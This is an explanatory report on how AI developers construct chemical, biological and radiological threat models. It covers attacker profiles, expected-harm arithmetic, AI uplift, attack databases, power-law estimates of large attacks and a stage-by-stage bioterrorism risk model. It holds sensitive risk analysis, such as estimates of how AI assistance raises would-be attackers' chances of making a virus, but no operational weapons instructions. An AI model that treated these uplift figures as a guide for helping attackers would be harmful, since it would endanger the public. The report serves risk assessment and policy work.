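# How AI developers build and revise chemical, biological and radiological threat models from attack data

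## What a weapons threat model contains

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, with what help from an AI model and with what result. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write threat models to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and which uses to restrict. Many of these threat models cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The knowledge behind such weapons is difficult to restrict because it also has ordinary uses. For example, a model that is good at biology can help with medical research and could also help someone build a weapon.

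METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the idea of a published safety policy for advanced AI in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies in December 2025, and listed help with biological weapons among the three most common threat models in them. The term "threat model" has an older, narrower meaning in computer security. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes it from the broader "risk modelling" because a threat implies an attacker and some AI dangers have none. The narrower term fits here because a weapons attack always has an attacker.

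### The parts of the account

A threat model first describes the attacker, or actor, and companies have often done this loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in twelve companies' policies as they stood in April 2026. Some companies gave a level of education, a budget and a length of time. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang proposes replacing the labels with six attributes, each divided into tiers: skill with AI tools, prior knowledge of the weapons field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money (from under $1,000 to over $10 million) and time (from under a day to more than six months). The attributes are separate because a real attacker can rank high on some and low on others. A small extremist cell may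 have little money and no laboratory, yet know the subject well and have months to work, so neither "low-skilled" nor "well-resourced" describes it accurately.

Zhang's scheme covers attackers' capabilities but not their motives. Motive needs its own entry because it determines whether a capable person tries to attack and how many people they mean to hurt. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they could lose recruits, money and legitimacy.

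The threat model next specifies the weapon type and the scope of the scenario. A narrow scope allows more careful work. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, partly because they are among the least able to succeed today and AI could therefore change their prospects the most. States, larger groups and other weapons each need a separate analysis.

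A threat model then sets out the stages of an attack in order. Broadly, the attacker must form the intent, plan, get the means, prepare the weapon and use it, all without being caught. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single technical step would stop every attempt, and that removing any one of these obstacles would not guarantee success. So the effect of AI help at one stage depends on how strong the barriers are at the others.

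A threat model has to tie the AI's contribution to a specific stage of the attack. For planning, Kempkey and colleagues explain that chatbots offer a new kind of help because they can answer follow-up questions, unlike a printed manual, and adapt to the person asking without bringing in a human mentor, who might be an informant. Whether that help matters depends on what the same actor could have done without AI, using books, search engines and acquaintances. A threat model that omits this comparison attributes everything the attacker achieves to the AI model. The threat model ends with the harm that would follow, in deaths, injuries or money.

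### From threat model to safeguard

People often use "threat model", "risk estimate", "capability threshold" and "safeguard" as if they were interchangeable. They are separate things, and in principle each leads to the next. An invented example shows the order:

1. Threat model: a person with a science degree and no weapons experience tries to make a known chemical weapon with an AI model's guidance.
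   ↓ *analysts add numbers for how often, how likely and how bad*
2. Risk estimate: such attacks would kill so many people in an average year without AI, and so many more with it.
   ↓ *the developer asks which model ability accounts for the difference*
3. Capability threshold: a model that can significantly help such a person needs stronger protection.
   ↓ *the developer tests the model, and acts if it reaches the threshold*
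4. Safeguard: the developer trains the model to refuse, adds classifiers (separate models that read requests and answers and block restricted subjects), checks who its users are, and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft.

In practice developers tend to skip the risk estimate. In the policy that METR quoted, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then defines its thresholds as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them, without first estimating yearly deaths. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that such thresholds measure abilities, which are only the source of the risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, that a test score does not show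 how probable or severe the harm would be, or whether the safeguards are in proportion to it.

Murray and colleagues think a poor numerical estimate of risk is better than none, because evidence can show that it is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its developers know they have to revise it, whereas nobody can refute a forecast that risk will grow "significantly". Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where US regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Jackson and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison, since engineers can list the ways an aircraft fails and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. The case for numbers is also weaker for weapons than for cybercrime, where Murray and colleagues tested their method. Cybercrime causes losses every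 year that can be used to check a forecast, while mass-casualty biological attacks are so rare that a forecast could be badly wrong for decades without any event to expose it. Even without numbers, writing the scenario down exposes assumptions and weak links, which Jackson and colleagues count as a benefit in itself.

### The expected-harm relation

Those who do estimate the risk mostly start from one multiplication:

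*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

Kempkey and colleagues apply this relation to catastrophic terrorism. Murray and colleagues split its first term into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year in the past, and it serves as the starting value for attempts or successful attacks. Severity is the harm done by one event, usually measured in deaths, injuries or money.

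In an invented example, attackers make one attempt every five years (0.2 a year), one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills 50 people. Expected harm is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 50, or one death a year, although the deaths would actually come from one successful attack about every fifty years. If AI doubles the chance of success, expected harm rises to two deaths a year, or to four if AI also doubles the number of attempts. Severity can outweigh the other factors. An attack that would kill a million people, with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, also adds one expected death a year, which is why very unlikely biological scenarios take up so much of the discussion.

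Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning has "a realistic possibility" of increasing attempts in the near term, and the same for success, but is unlikely to increase severity. As AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) improve, they expect a rise in attempts and success to become likely and a rise in severity to become a realistic possibility. These judgements cover the direction of change but not its size, so even a likely rise may be very small.

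Their reason for restraint is that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. Instructions for making bombs circulated freely for decades without a surge in sophisticated attacks, because an attacker also needs materials, a working organisation and enough luck to go unnoticed. A chatbot's advice does not directly provide any of these, or by itself create a motive. But it could still lead to more attempts, because someone who has always wanted to attack and thought it hopeless may reconsider once success looks possible. Righetti's calculation allows for a similar effect. In the scenario with capable AI, the share of people without specialist training who attempt an attack in a given year doubles. Righetti also estimates higher damages in scenarios where AI helps to discover new agents, so AI could make attacks more severe as well.

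The most detailed test of the relation comes from computer crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, modelled nine attack scenarios and estimated that current AI raised the risk in seven of them. The increase was spread fairly evenly across the number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the damage. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions. The same even spread should not be expected for weapons attacks, which have physical stages that computer attacks mostly lack.

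Multiplying the factors also implicitly assumes that they are independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Five parameters form ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten parameters form forty-five. For weapons, the most likely correlation is between the chance of success and severity, because a large, well-funded group is both more likely to succeed and able to do more damage when it does. Multiplying the average chance of success by the average severity therefore underestimates the expected harm.

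### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using an AI model, compared with the tools available without it. (Writers on cyber risk use the word more broadly, for an increase in any factor of the relation.) Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Of the policies that METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI's measured help for novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measured added harm against a world without generative AI. A developer that compared its model with rival models already on the market would report a much smaller figure for the same abilities. The choice of attacker matters as much as the baseline. Zhang observes that two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, in which case their results cannot be compared.

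Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to what others already cause, while absolute risk is the total if all developers acted alike. In the earlier invented example, AI doubled the expected toll from one death a year to two. If one company's unprotected model caused that increase and a second company then released an equally capable unprotected model, the second company's marginal risk would be close to zero, because an attacker could already use the first model. The absolute risk would still be two deaths a year. Every later company could truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing, and the total would never come down. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of whether one release changes anything, but a poor guide to what the whole industry should do.

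### Where the figures come from

Attack databases supply base rates, past severity, and the types of actor and weapon involved. They contain few examples of rare events, and their sources can disagree widely about how much harm was done. Few biological attacks are on record, and Murray and colleagues use the lack of attacks in recent years to set an upper limit on the risk. That limit applies to the conditions of those years and may not hold if conditions change. Incident records also seldom show what part AI played. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI tools spread into ordinary work, attacks carried out without them will become hard to find, which would leave no baseline for measuring uplift.

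Intelligence assessments can cover the intentions and resources of groups that have not yet acted, which no database records. They are mainly evidence about whether groups will attempt an attack. They usually express likelihood in words, and outsiders can seldom inspect the evidence behind them. Some government assessments instead address whether groups would be able to carry out an attack. A 2024 report by the US Department of Homeland Security, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, concluded that language models had lowered the knowledge barrier for traditional biological agents, but that new or enhanced agents would probably still require specialists at most stages.

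Much of the data that a weapons threat model needs is missing, so experts estimate it in workshops. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a range for each factor, then simulate thousands of combinations to estimate the overall uncertainty. This method can cover any term in the relation, including events that have never happened. But experts need data to calibrate their estimates, so their judgement cannot fully replace the missing evidence. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

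The best way to measure uplift is a trial in which researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare the results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls such trials the most direct approach and uses automated question sets as a stand-in. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary web search. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, which depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists tacit knowledge and uncertain, variable biological data among the reasons uplift in biology is hard to measure. Results also vary with the choice of volunteers, the time allowed and the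 task, and even a perfect trial would not measure how many people want to attack.

Misuse that companies detect on their own services involves real people making real requests, so it can show that attempts exist and what kind of help people seek. It seldom shows what would have happened next, or whether the help made a difference. Kempkey and colleagues found several attacks and plots in 2025 whose planners had used AI, but little evidence that it had improved the outcome. Each company also sees only its own users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on a private machine, where no company sees the requests.

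## What the record of past attacks shows

Individuals and groups outside government have rarely attacked with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and most who did so killed nobody. A few attacks caused a large share of the casualties. Most of the figures on these attacks come from three collections, whose totals differ because their compilers counted different things.

### The main collections

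The Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database covers the widest range of activity. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles it from public sources. According to START's description of the database, it includes attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", as long as the motive was ideological. In *Pick Your POICN*, which introduced the database to other researchers, Binder and Ackerman (2019) counted 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

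START has since updated and renamed its database. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 ended earlier because the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them. Of all events, 76.9 percent involved chemical weapons, 22.3 percent biological weapons, 9.6 percent radiological material and 3 percent attempts to acquire nuclear material. These shares total more than 100 percent because some plotters pursued several types.

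Among the 284 attacks, the chemical share rises to 83.5 percent and the biological share falls to 9.9 percent, or 28 attacks. So about half of the chemical events got as far as an attempt, compared with about one in five biological events, though this comparison is rough because 51 events involved both types. Radiological attacks and attempts made up 1.7 percent of all events, or about ten, and the last was in 2009.

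START's Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers terrorism with every kind of weapon but leaves out plots that were never attempted. In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021) searched it for the years 1970 to 2018, discarded ambiguous cases, and found 390 CBRN attacks, less than 0.3 percent of the terrorist attacks in the database.

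The oldest of the three collections covers only biological weapons, but it goes back to 1900 and includes criminals as well as terrorists. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, defined a terrorist by ideological motive and a criminal by motives such as revenge or money. By the revision of February 2001, Carus had researched 269 alleged cases, including 20 that involved covert action by states. Among the rest, Carus could confirm 180:

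| Stage reached | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes. Counting all 180 cases as biological attacks would overstate the number of attacks in the twentieth century more than eightfold. Even an "acquired and used" case was not necessarily a successful attack. Carus could verify human illness in only one of the five terrorist cases.

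### Frequency and casualties by weapon type

Tin and colleagues' figures from the GTD allow the most direct comparison between weapon types because the same definition is used throughout. The yearly rates and averages below are calculated from their totals.

| Weapon type | Attacks, 1970–2018 | Attacks per year | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 347 | 7.1 | 921 | 13,361 | 2.7 |
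| Biological | 31 | 0.6 | 9 | 806 | 0.3 |
| Radiological | 12 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 390 | 8.0 | 930 | 14,167 | 2.4 |

Chemical attacks dominate on every measure. The row for radiological attacks covers only twelve events, which are too few to show what a successful attack would do, so it gives developers little reason to make radiological weapons a lower priority.

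Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, carried out the two best-known chemical attacks. In June 1994 it attacked the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later, and injuring hundreds. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people. Tin and colleagues counted 5,500 injured. The cult also tried to use biological weapons, but Carus found no verified illness from those attempts.

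The biological attack with the most casualties took place in Oregon in September 1984, when members of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a commune in the area, made an estimated 751 people ill. About 45 were hospitalized and nobody died. The deadliest biological attack was the series of anthrax letters mailed in the United States in autumn 2001, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that a US government scientist had acted alone, but he had died in 2008, before any trial, so no court tested that conclusion.

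None of these figures includes attacks by states. Frischknecht, in *The History of Biological Warfare*, estimates that biological weapons and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, mainly in Japanese attacks on China during the Second World War. Armies have also killed many people with chemical weapons, from the First World War to the war in Syria. These deaths show how much harm a government with laboratories, factories and trained troops can do with such weapons. They are poor evidence of what a small group or a single person could do, so analysts should not add them to the terrorist record when they estimate a base rate or a typical death toll.

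### Why the average attack is misleading

There is hardly such a thing as a typical attack, although the last column of the table suggests that a typical chemical attack kills two or three people. Of the 284 attacks and attempts that Binder counted, only 65 (23 percent) are known to have killed anyone with the weapon itself, though the number of deaths in another 28 is unclear from public sources. The Tokyo attack alone accounts for about 41 percent of the chemical injuries in the GTD. The Oregon poisoning, with its 751 cases, would make up 93 percent of the biological injuries, and the 2001 letters would make up more than half of the biological deaths.

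An older dataset shows the effect even more clearly. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found 19 chemical or biological attacks since 1968 that had killed or injured at least one person, with an average of 274 casualties per attack. The Tokyo attack accounted for 5,012 of those casualties, and without it the average falls to about 11. Clauset and colleagues add that the Tokyo figure is erroneously high.

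Neither average is much use for planning. A hospital that prepared for 274 casualties would have far more capacity than nearly every attack requires, but far too little for the largest one. The expected-harm calculation has a similar problem. If analysts leave out the largest attack as a freak event, they discard most of the harm, but if they include it, their estimate changes greatly whenever someone corrects its toll or another large attack occurs.

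### The mathematics of very large attacks

Statisticians can partly answer whether the largest attacks are freak events. Clauset and colleagues studied 10,878 terrorist events with casualties, covering all weapons, and found that severity roughly follows a power law, in which the number of events falls by the same factor each time their size rises by a given multiple. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that events many times larger than the average are rare but still far more common than a bell curve would predict.

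Clauset and colleagues illustrate the difference with human height, which follows a bell curve. They calculate that if heights followed a power law with about the same average, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The number of deaths in terrorist attacks does vary this much. Most attacks kill nobody or a few people, while the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749.

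The probability of an attack with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α, where α (alpha) measures how quickly large attacks become rare, so the share of attacks with *at least* *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −(α − 1). *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) puts α at about 2.4 for attacks with ten or more deaths. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are then about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, because 10 to the power 1.4 is about 25. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again.

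Clauset and Woodard used this pattern to ask how likely an attack as large as the one on New York had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack itself, so that it could not influence the answer. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Iraq in August 2007, had killed about 500 people. A simple version of their calculation goes as follows:

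1. In the data, 994 attacks killed at least ten people.
2. Under the power law, the chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 is (2,749 ÷ 10) to the power −1.4, or about 0.000385.
3. The expected number of such attacks over the whole period is 994 × 0.000385, or about 0.38.
4. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32 percent.

Clauset and Woodard's full method also accounts for uncertainty about the curve. They drew thousands of random samples from the historical attacks, fitted a new curve to each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. They repeated this with two other curves that fit the data about as well but fall faster at the extreme end. The power law gave a probability of 30 or 35 percent, depending on how they chose where the tail begins, and the alternatives gave 19 and 11 percent. They concluded that an attack of this size was not a statistical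 outlier, and that the same broad processes could produce small and very large attacks.

Clauset and Woodard's estimates by weapon type are more relevant to CBRN threat models. They estimated a 2.3 percent chance that a chemical or biological attack would have killed at least 2,749 people at some point in the forty years, with a range from zero to 8.5 percent. The estimate for explosives was 37 percent. Chemical and biological attacks have a heavier tail than attacks with guns or bombs, so any given chemical or biological attack is more likely to be extremely large. But these attacks have been so much rarer at every size that they contributed less to the total risk.

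This estimate needs more caution than the one for terrorism as a whole. The earlier study by Clauset and colleagues estimated an α of 1.5 ± 0.2 for the chemical and biological tail from those same 19 events. A power law with an α of 2 or less has no finite average, so the calculated average keeps rising as events accumulate. Population size limits the deaths in any real attack, but a calculation of average deaths would then depend mainly on where the analyst set that limit, and 19 events, one of them wrongly recorded, cannot determine it.

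The curve also extends a pattern from past attacks to larger ones that may work differently. A contagious disease, unlike a bomb blast, can keep spreading after the attack. No terrorist attack on record has caused an epidemic, so the data contain no example of this. Clauset and Woodard themselves say the lack of a tested model of causes is most serious for CBRN attacks.

### The assumptions behind the curve

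The calculation assumes that attacks are independent and all come from one unchanging distribution. Neither assumption is strictly true. Clauset and colleagues call the correlations between attacks obvious, since groups run campaigns and imitate each other. Clauset and Woodard defend the simplification for the whole world over several decades, where many local differences may average out. They found that deadly attacks per year rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed close to 8 percent. They do not claim that the simplification holds for a single country or over very long periods.

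"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" estimated the chance of another attack as large as the September 11 attack on New York in the decade from 2012 to 2021. The chance was 4 to 12 percent if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent with 2,000 a year, and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000 a year. The distribution of attack sizes had stayed stable for decades, so most of the uncertainty came from how common terrorism would be, which is a political question that fitting a better curve does not answer.

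Other statisticians questioned the estimate's assumptions and its usefulness. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), the journal's note on the debate, records doubts about how best to model rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), one of the published replies, converts the main result to a daily probability. A probability of 11 to 35 percent over forty years sounds ominous, but the equivalent daily probability of around 1 in 100,000 sounds harmless, and the reply argues that neither figure is useful for decisions. A yearly figure avoids the worst of this problem, which is one reason risk estimates for AI misuse are usually yearly.

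The data also reflect decades of police work and other prevention. Clauset and Woodard note that their probabilities apply only to a world with similar efforts to stop attacks. If governments had done less, there might have been more attacks, and some might have been larger.

### What fifty years without an event can show

The most severe biological scenarios have never happened, so there is no data to fit a curve to. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) contains nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2018, and Binder counts 546 known deaths from all CBRN attacks between 1990 and 2024. In the public record of the past fifty years, therefore, no biological attack by a non-state group has killed more than a thousand people. This record supports a much weaker conclusion than that the risk is close to zero.

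Suppose that such attacks happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in 50 years is e^(−50*r*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with 50 quiet years, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *r*:

e^(−50*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0 ÷ 50 = 0.06

The upper bound on the attack rate is therefore about 6 percent a year, or one attack every 17 years. If the true rate were higher, a period this long without an attack would occur less than one time in twenty. This calculation uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that approximates the bound by dividing three by the number of years without an event.

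The bound is weak because much lower rates also fit the record. At a true rate of 2 percent a year, 50 years without an attack would happen 37 percent of the time. At 1 percent they would happen 61 percent of the time, and at 0.1 percent, 95 percent of the time. The record is too short to tell these rates apart, although they imply very different amounts of harm. If each attack killed a million people, a rate of 6 percent would mean 60,000 expected deaths a year and a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1 percent a year would take 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 3,000. Analysts who want a yearly estimate have to add other evidence, as Righetti did with case studies and expert judgement.

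The bound also depends on when the count starts. Starting in 1990, as POICN does, gives 35 quiet years and raises the bound to almost 9 percent. Starting in 1900 would lower it to about 2.4 percent, but would assume that a year in the 1920s is informative about the risk today, which few people would accept given how much biology has changed in a century.

The assumption of a constant rate is the most doubtful part of the calculation. If the true rate was 0.1 percent a year for forty years and then rose to 2 percent for the last ten, the chance of no attack in the whole period would still be 79 percent. The count of attacks could therefore stay at zero despite a twentyfold rise in the danger.

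The rate of smaller attacks in Binder's data also varied over time. Events of all kinds increased quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Aum Shinrikyo accounts for a peak in attacks in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for another in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, for a third from 2014 to 2017. Since 2021, every recorded attack has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. At least 43 percent of all the attacks happened near the fighting in an active insurgency.

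This pattern means that attacks depend heavily on whether a few determined groups exist. Ten quiet years in a row can all reflect the absence of such a group, so they are not ten independent tests of the danger, and the quiet could end quickly if one formed. The decline since 2000 is still evidence against the view, widely held at the time, that these attacks were bound to become more frequent. Carus wrote of "an explosion of interest" among criminals and expected future attacks to be deadlier. The anthrax letters followed within months of the 2001 revision and seemed to confirm his warning, but the wave of biological attacks that many feared did not come.

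### What the databases miss

All these counts depend on what becomes public. Binder's team used no restricted government material and interviewed no investigators. If an intelligence service stops a plot and keeps it secret, the plot never enters the database. An attack can also go unrecognised for a time, particularly if it looks like a natural outbreak. The first official account of the Oregon poisoning appeared in 1997, thirteen years after the attack. START's researchers rechecked the years since 2000 for cases they had missed, because details often emerge late.

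Countries also differ in how much they disclose. The United States accounts for 21 percent of Binder's events and more than a third of the individuals in a companion database of perpetrators. Binder thinks the main reason is probably the openness of American courts rather than an unusual number of attackers. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two other events in 35 years. A global base rate calculated from these figures partly reflects which governments publish their cases.

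Hoaxes distort the record in the opposite direction. A hoax requires no weapon, so it shows little more than that someone wanted to frighten people. Of the 180 cases that Carus confirmed, 153 date from the 1990s. No terrorist or criminal was identified in 94 of these, and nearly all cases of that kind were anthrax hoaxes. Earlier compilers also often accepted weak reports. START criticises most older datasets for treating all sources as equally reliable and doing little to check whether an event had taken place. Breiger (2016) is also concerned about reliability and recommends comparing several sources, assuming that each is biased.

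Abandoned plots are harder to find than attacks but may be more informative. Binder knows of 32 cases in which plotters voluntarily gave up a CBRN plan. In at least 12 of these cases, they then turned to a conventional attack. There may be many more such cases, since people who carried out a bombing or a shooting could have considered a chemical weapon first without telling anyone. A count of completed attacks leaves out these plans, even though the plotters might have continued with them if an AI model had helped.

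The choice of definition can change the results as much as missing information does. The GTD includes a 1994 massacre of refugees in Rwanda, with 1,180 reported deaths, that is missing from Clauset and Woodard's main dataset. When they repeated their analysis with the GTD, the estimated chance of an attack as large as the one on New York rose from 35 to 53 percent. Compilers also disagree about what counts as one event. The data used by Clauset and colleagues split the attacks of 11 September 2001 into three events, one for each location. The GTD sometimes divides the deaths from one attack evenly between several entries, which Clauset and Woodard had to recombine.

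Casualty figures are no more consistent. Binder records at least 5,845 injuries in 284 attacks. If that total included the 5,500 injuries Tin and colleagues give for Tokyo, fewer than 350 would remain for all the other attacks since 1990. Yet Tin and colleagues count almost 7,900 chemical injuries besides those in Tokyo. Their period starts twenty years earlier, but the gap is so wide that the two databases probably also differ in whom they count as injured. Clauset and Woodard noticed that death tolls in the GTD fall suspiciously often on round numbers such as 20, 100 and 200, which is a sign of guesswork.

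The exclusion of ordinary crime from terrorism databases may be the most serious gap for AI threat models, which often concern a person acting alone. Individuals were responsible for only 14 percent of the ideological events in Binder's main database, compared with 64 percent for organised groups. In START's separate database of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, individuals account for 87 percent. These events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. START also found twelve individuals whose attacks had each killed five or more people, 203 in total. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. All twelve had criminal motives, so a base rate for lone attackers that comes only from terrorism databases leaves them out.

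That finding also makes it harder to assume, as is common, that a lack of expertise has kept deaths low. Binder concludes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. If so, an AI model could help them considerably. But START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 individuals in its perpetrator database, and most of the twelve deadliest lone attackers carried out their attacks without advanced training. None of the twelve caused an epidemic, so expertise may still matter for that, but their cases show that a count of attacks cannot establish how far a lack of skill, motive or opportunity limited other attackers.

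Almost all of the attackers on record also worked without today's AI tools. START's latest update extends its 35 years of data to June 2024, only about a year and a half after chatbots came into wide public use. Carus warned in 2001 that future behaviour could differ significantly from the past, and the spread of AI is one such change. The record is therefore more useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of AI than as a forecast.

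## Turning past attacks into a yearly risk estimate

No terrorist attack on record has caused an epidemic, so Righetti, who works at the AI policy institute GovAI, splits such an attack into stages and looks for evidence on each. The evidence comes from plots in the databases, events that only resemble one stage of an attack, and expert opinion. Righetti uses it to estimate the yearly probability that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people.

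### The six inputs

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

*people with enough training and money × share who could make a virus × share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does*

The first five replace attempts and success in the expected-harm relation, and the sixth is severity. The estimates differ between three groups of people. "Science graduates" means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The brackets show the range that Righetti thinks is 90 percent likely to contain the true value.

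| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Could make a virus | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) | Expert opinion, error rates in other skilled work |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) | Past plots, other crimes, expert opinion |
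| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | Past plots, other rare violence, expert opinion |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same | Private conversations with experts, an earlier risk assessment |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same | Natural epidemics |

The record of past attacks bears mainly on two of these inputs. To estimate the practical obstacles, Righetti used START's database, in which 45 percent of attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological one did. Even that share is probably too high, because successes are easier to observe than abandoned attempts. To estimate the share who would try, Righetti reviewed case studies and judged whether each attacker would plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been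 within reach. About two science graduates in thirty years seemed to fit, which Righetti converts to 0.01 per million people a year. This is only loosely a base rate, because it counts people who might have tried to start an epidemic but did not.

Where there was too little data on past attacks, Righetti used reference classes, which are groups of comparable events. Of 32 recorded plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured the target. Presidents have heavy protection, so Righetti took that 6 percent as a lower bound on practical success. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 high-value heists, which gave an upper bound of 78 percent. Righetti also used the plots against presidents to make a second estimate of intent, about 0.1 per million people a year. The final estimate of intent for science graduates lies between that figure and the one from the case studies.

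The estimates of laboratory skill rest mostly on expert opinion. An earlier panel of 12 experts put a novice's chance of success at 0 to 5 percent and a highly skilled person's at 55 to 75 percent. A larger survey implied about 1 percent for science graduates and 11 percent for people with biology doctorates, but individual answers differed by factors of a hundred or more. The estimate of the chance that a release becomes an epidemic also rests largely on private conversations, whose details Righetti withholds as sensitive.

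An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying as well as on their skill. Righetti looked at how long past attackers had prepared and, as a rough check, at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The model assumes that about half of those still trying give up each time the length of the project doubles. Of the people who would spend a month on such a project, about 32 percent would spend three months on it and 8 percent a year. Yet the survey's median answers imply that 85 percent of science graduates' chance of success comes from those who work for at least six months. AI would have to bring results within three to six months to make much difference to most would-be attackers.

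To estimate deaths, Righetti used natural epidemics, which have a heavy-tailed distribution much like that of terrorist attacks. Most of the averages Righetti compared fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### The central case

Righetti then supposes that AI systems pass two tests. In a randomised laboratory trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In a planning exercise, science graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges scores at seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

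In the model, the laboratory result raises science graduates' success rate from 1 to 11 percent. Righetti assumes that the same AI would also double the rate for people with biology doctorates to 40 percent and raise everyone else's to 1 percent. The share who try doubles in the two less trained groups. People who could do the laboratory work only with AI would on average be less capable than those who could do it alone, and so worse at overcoming the practical obstacles. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this, so that help changes no number in the model.

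The central estimates alone reproduce the result. For science graduates without AI, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 capable people. At 0.03 attempts per million such people a year, they would release a virus about 16 times in 10,000 years.

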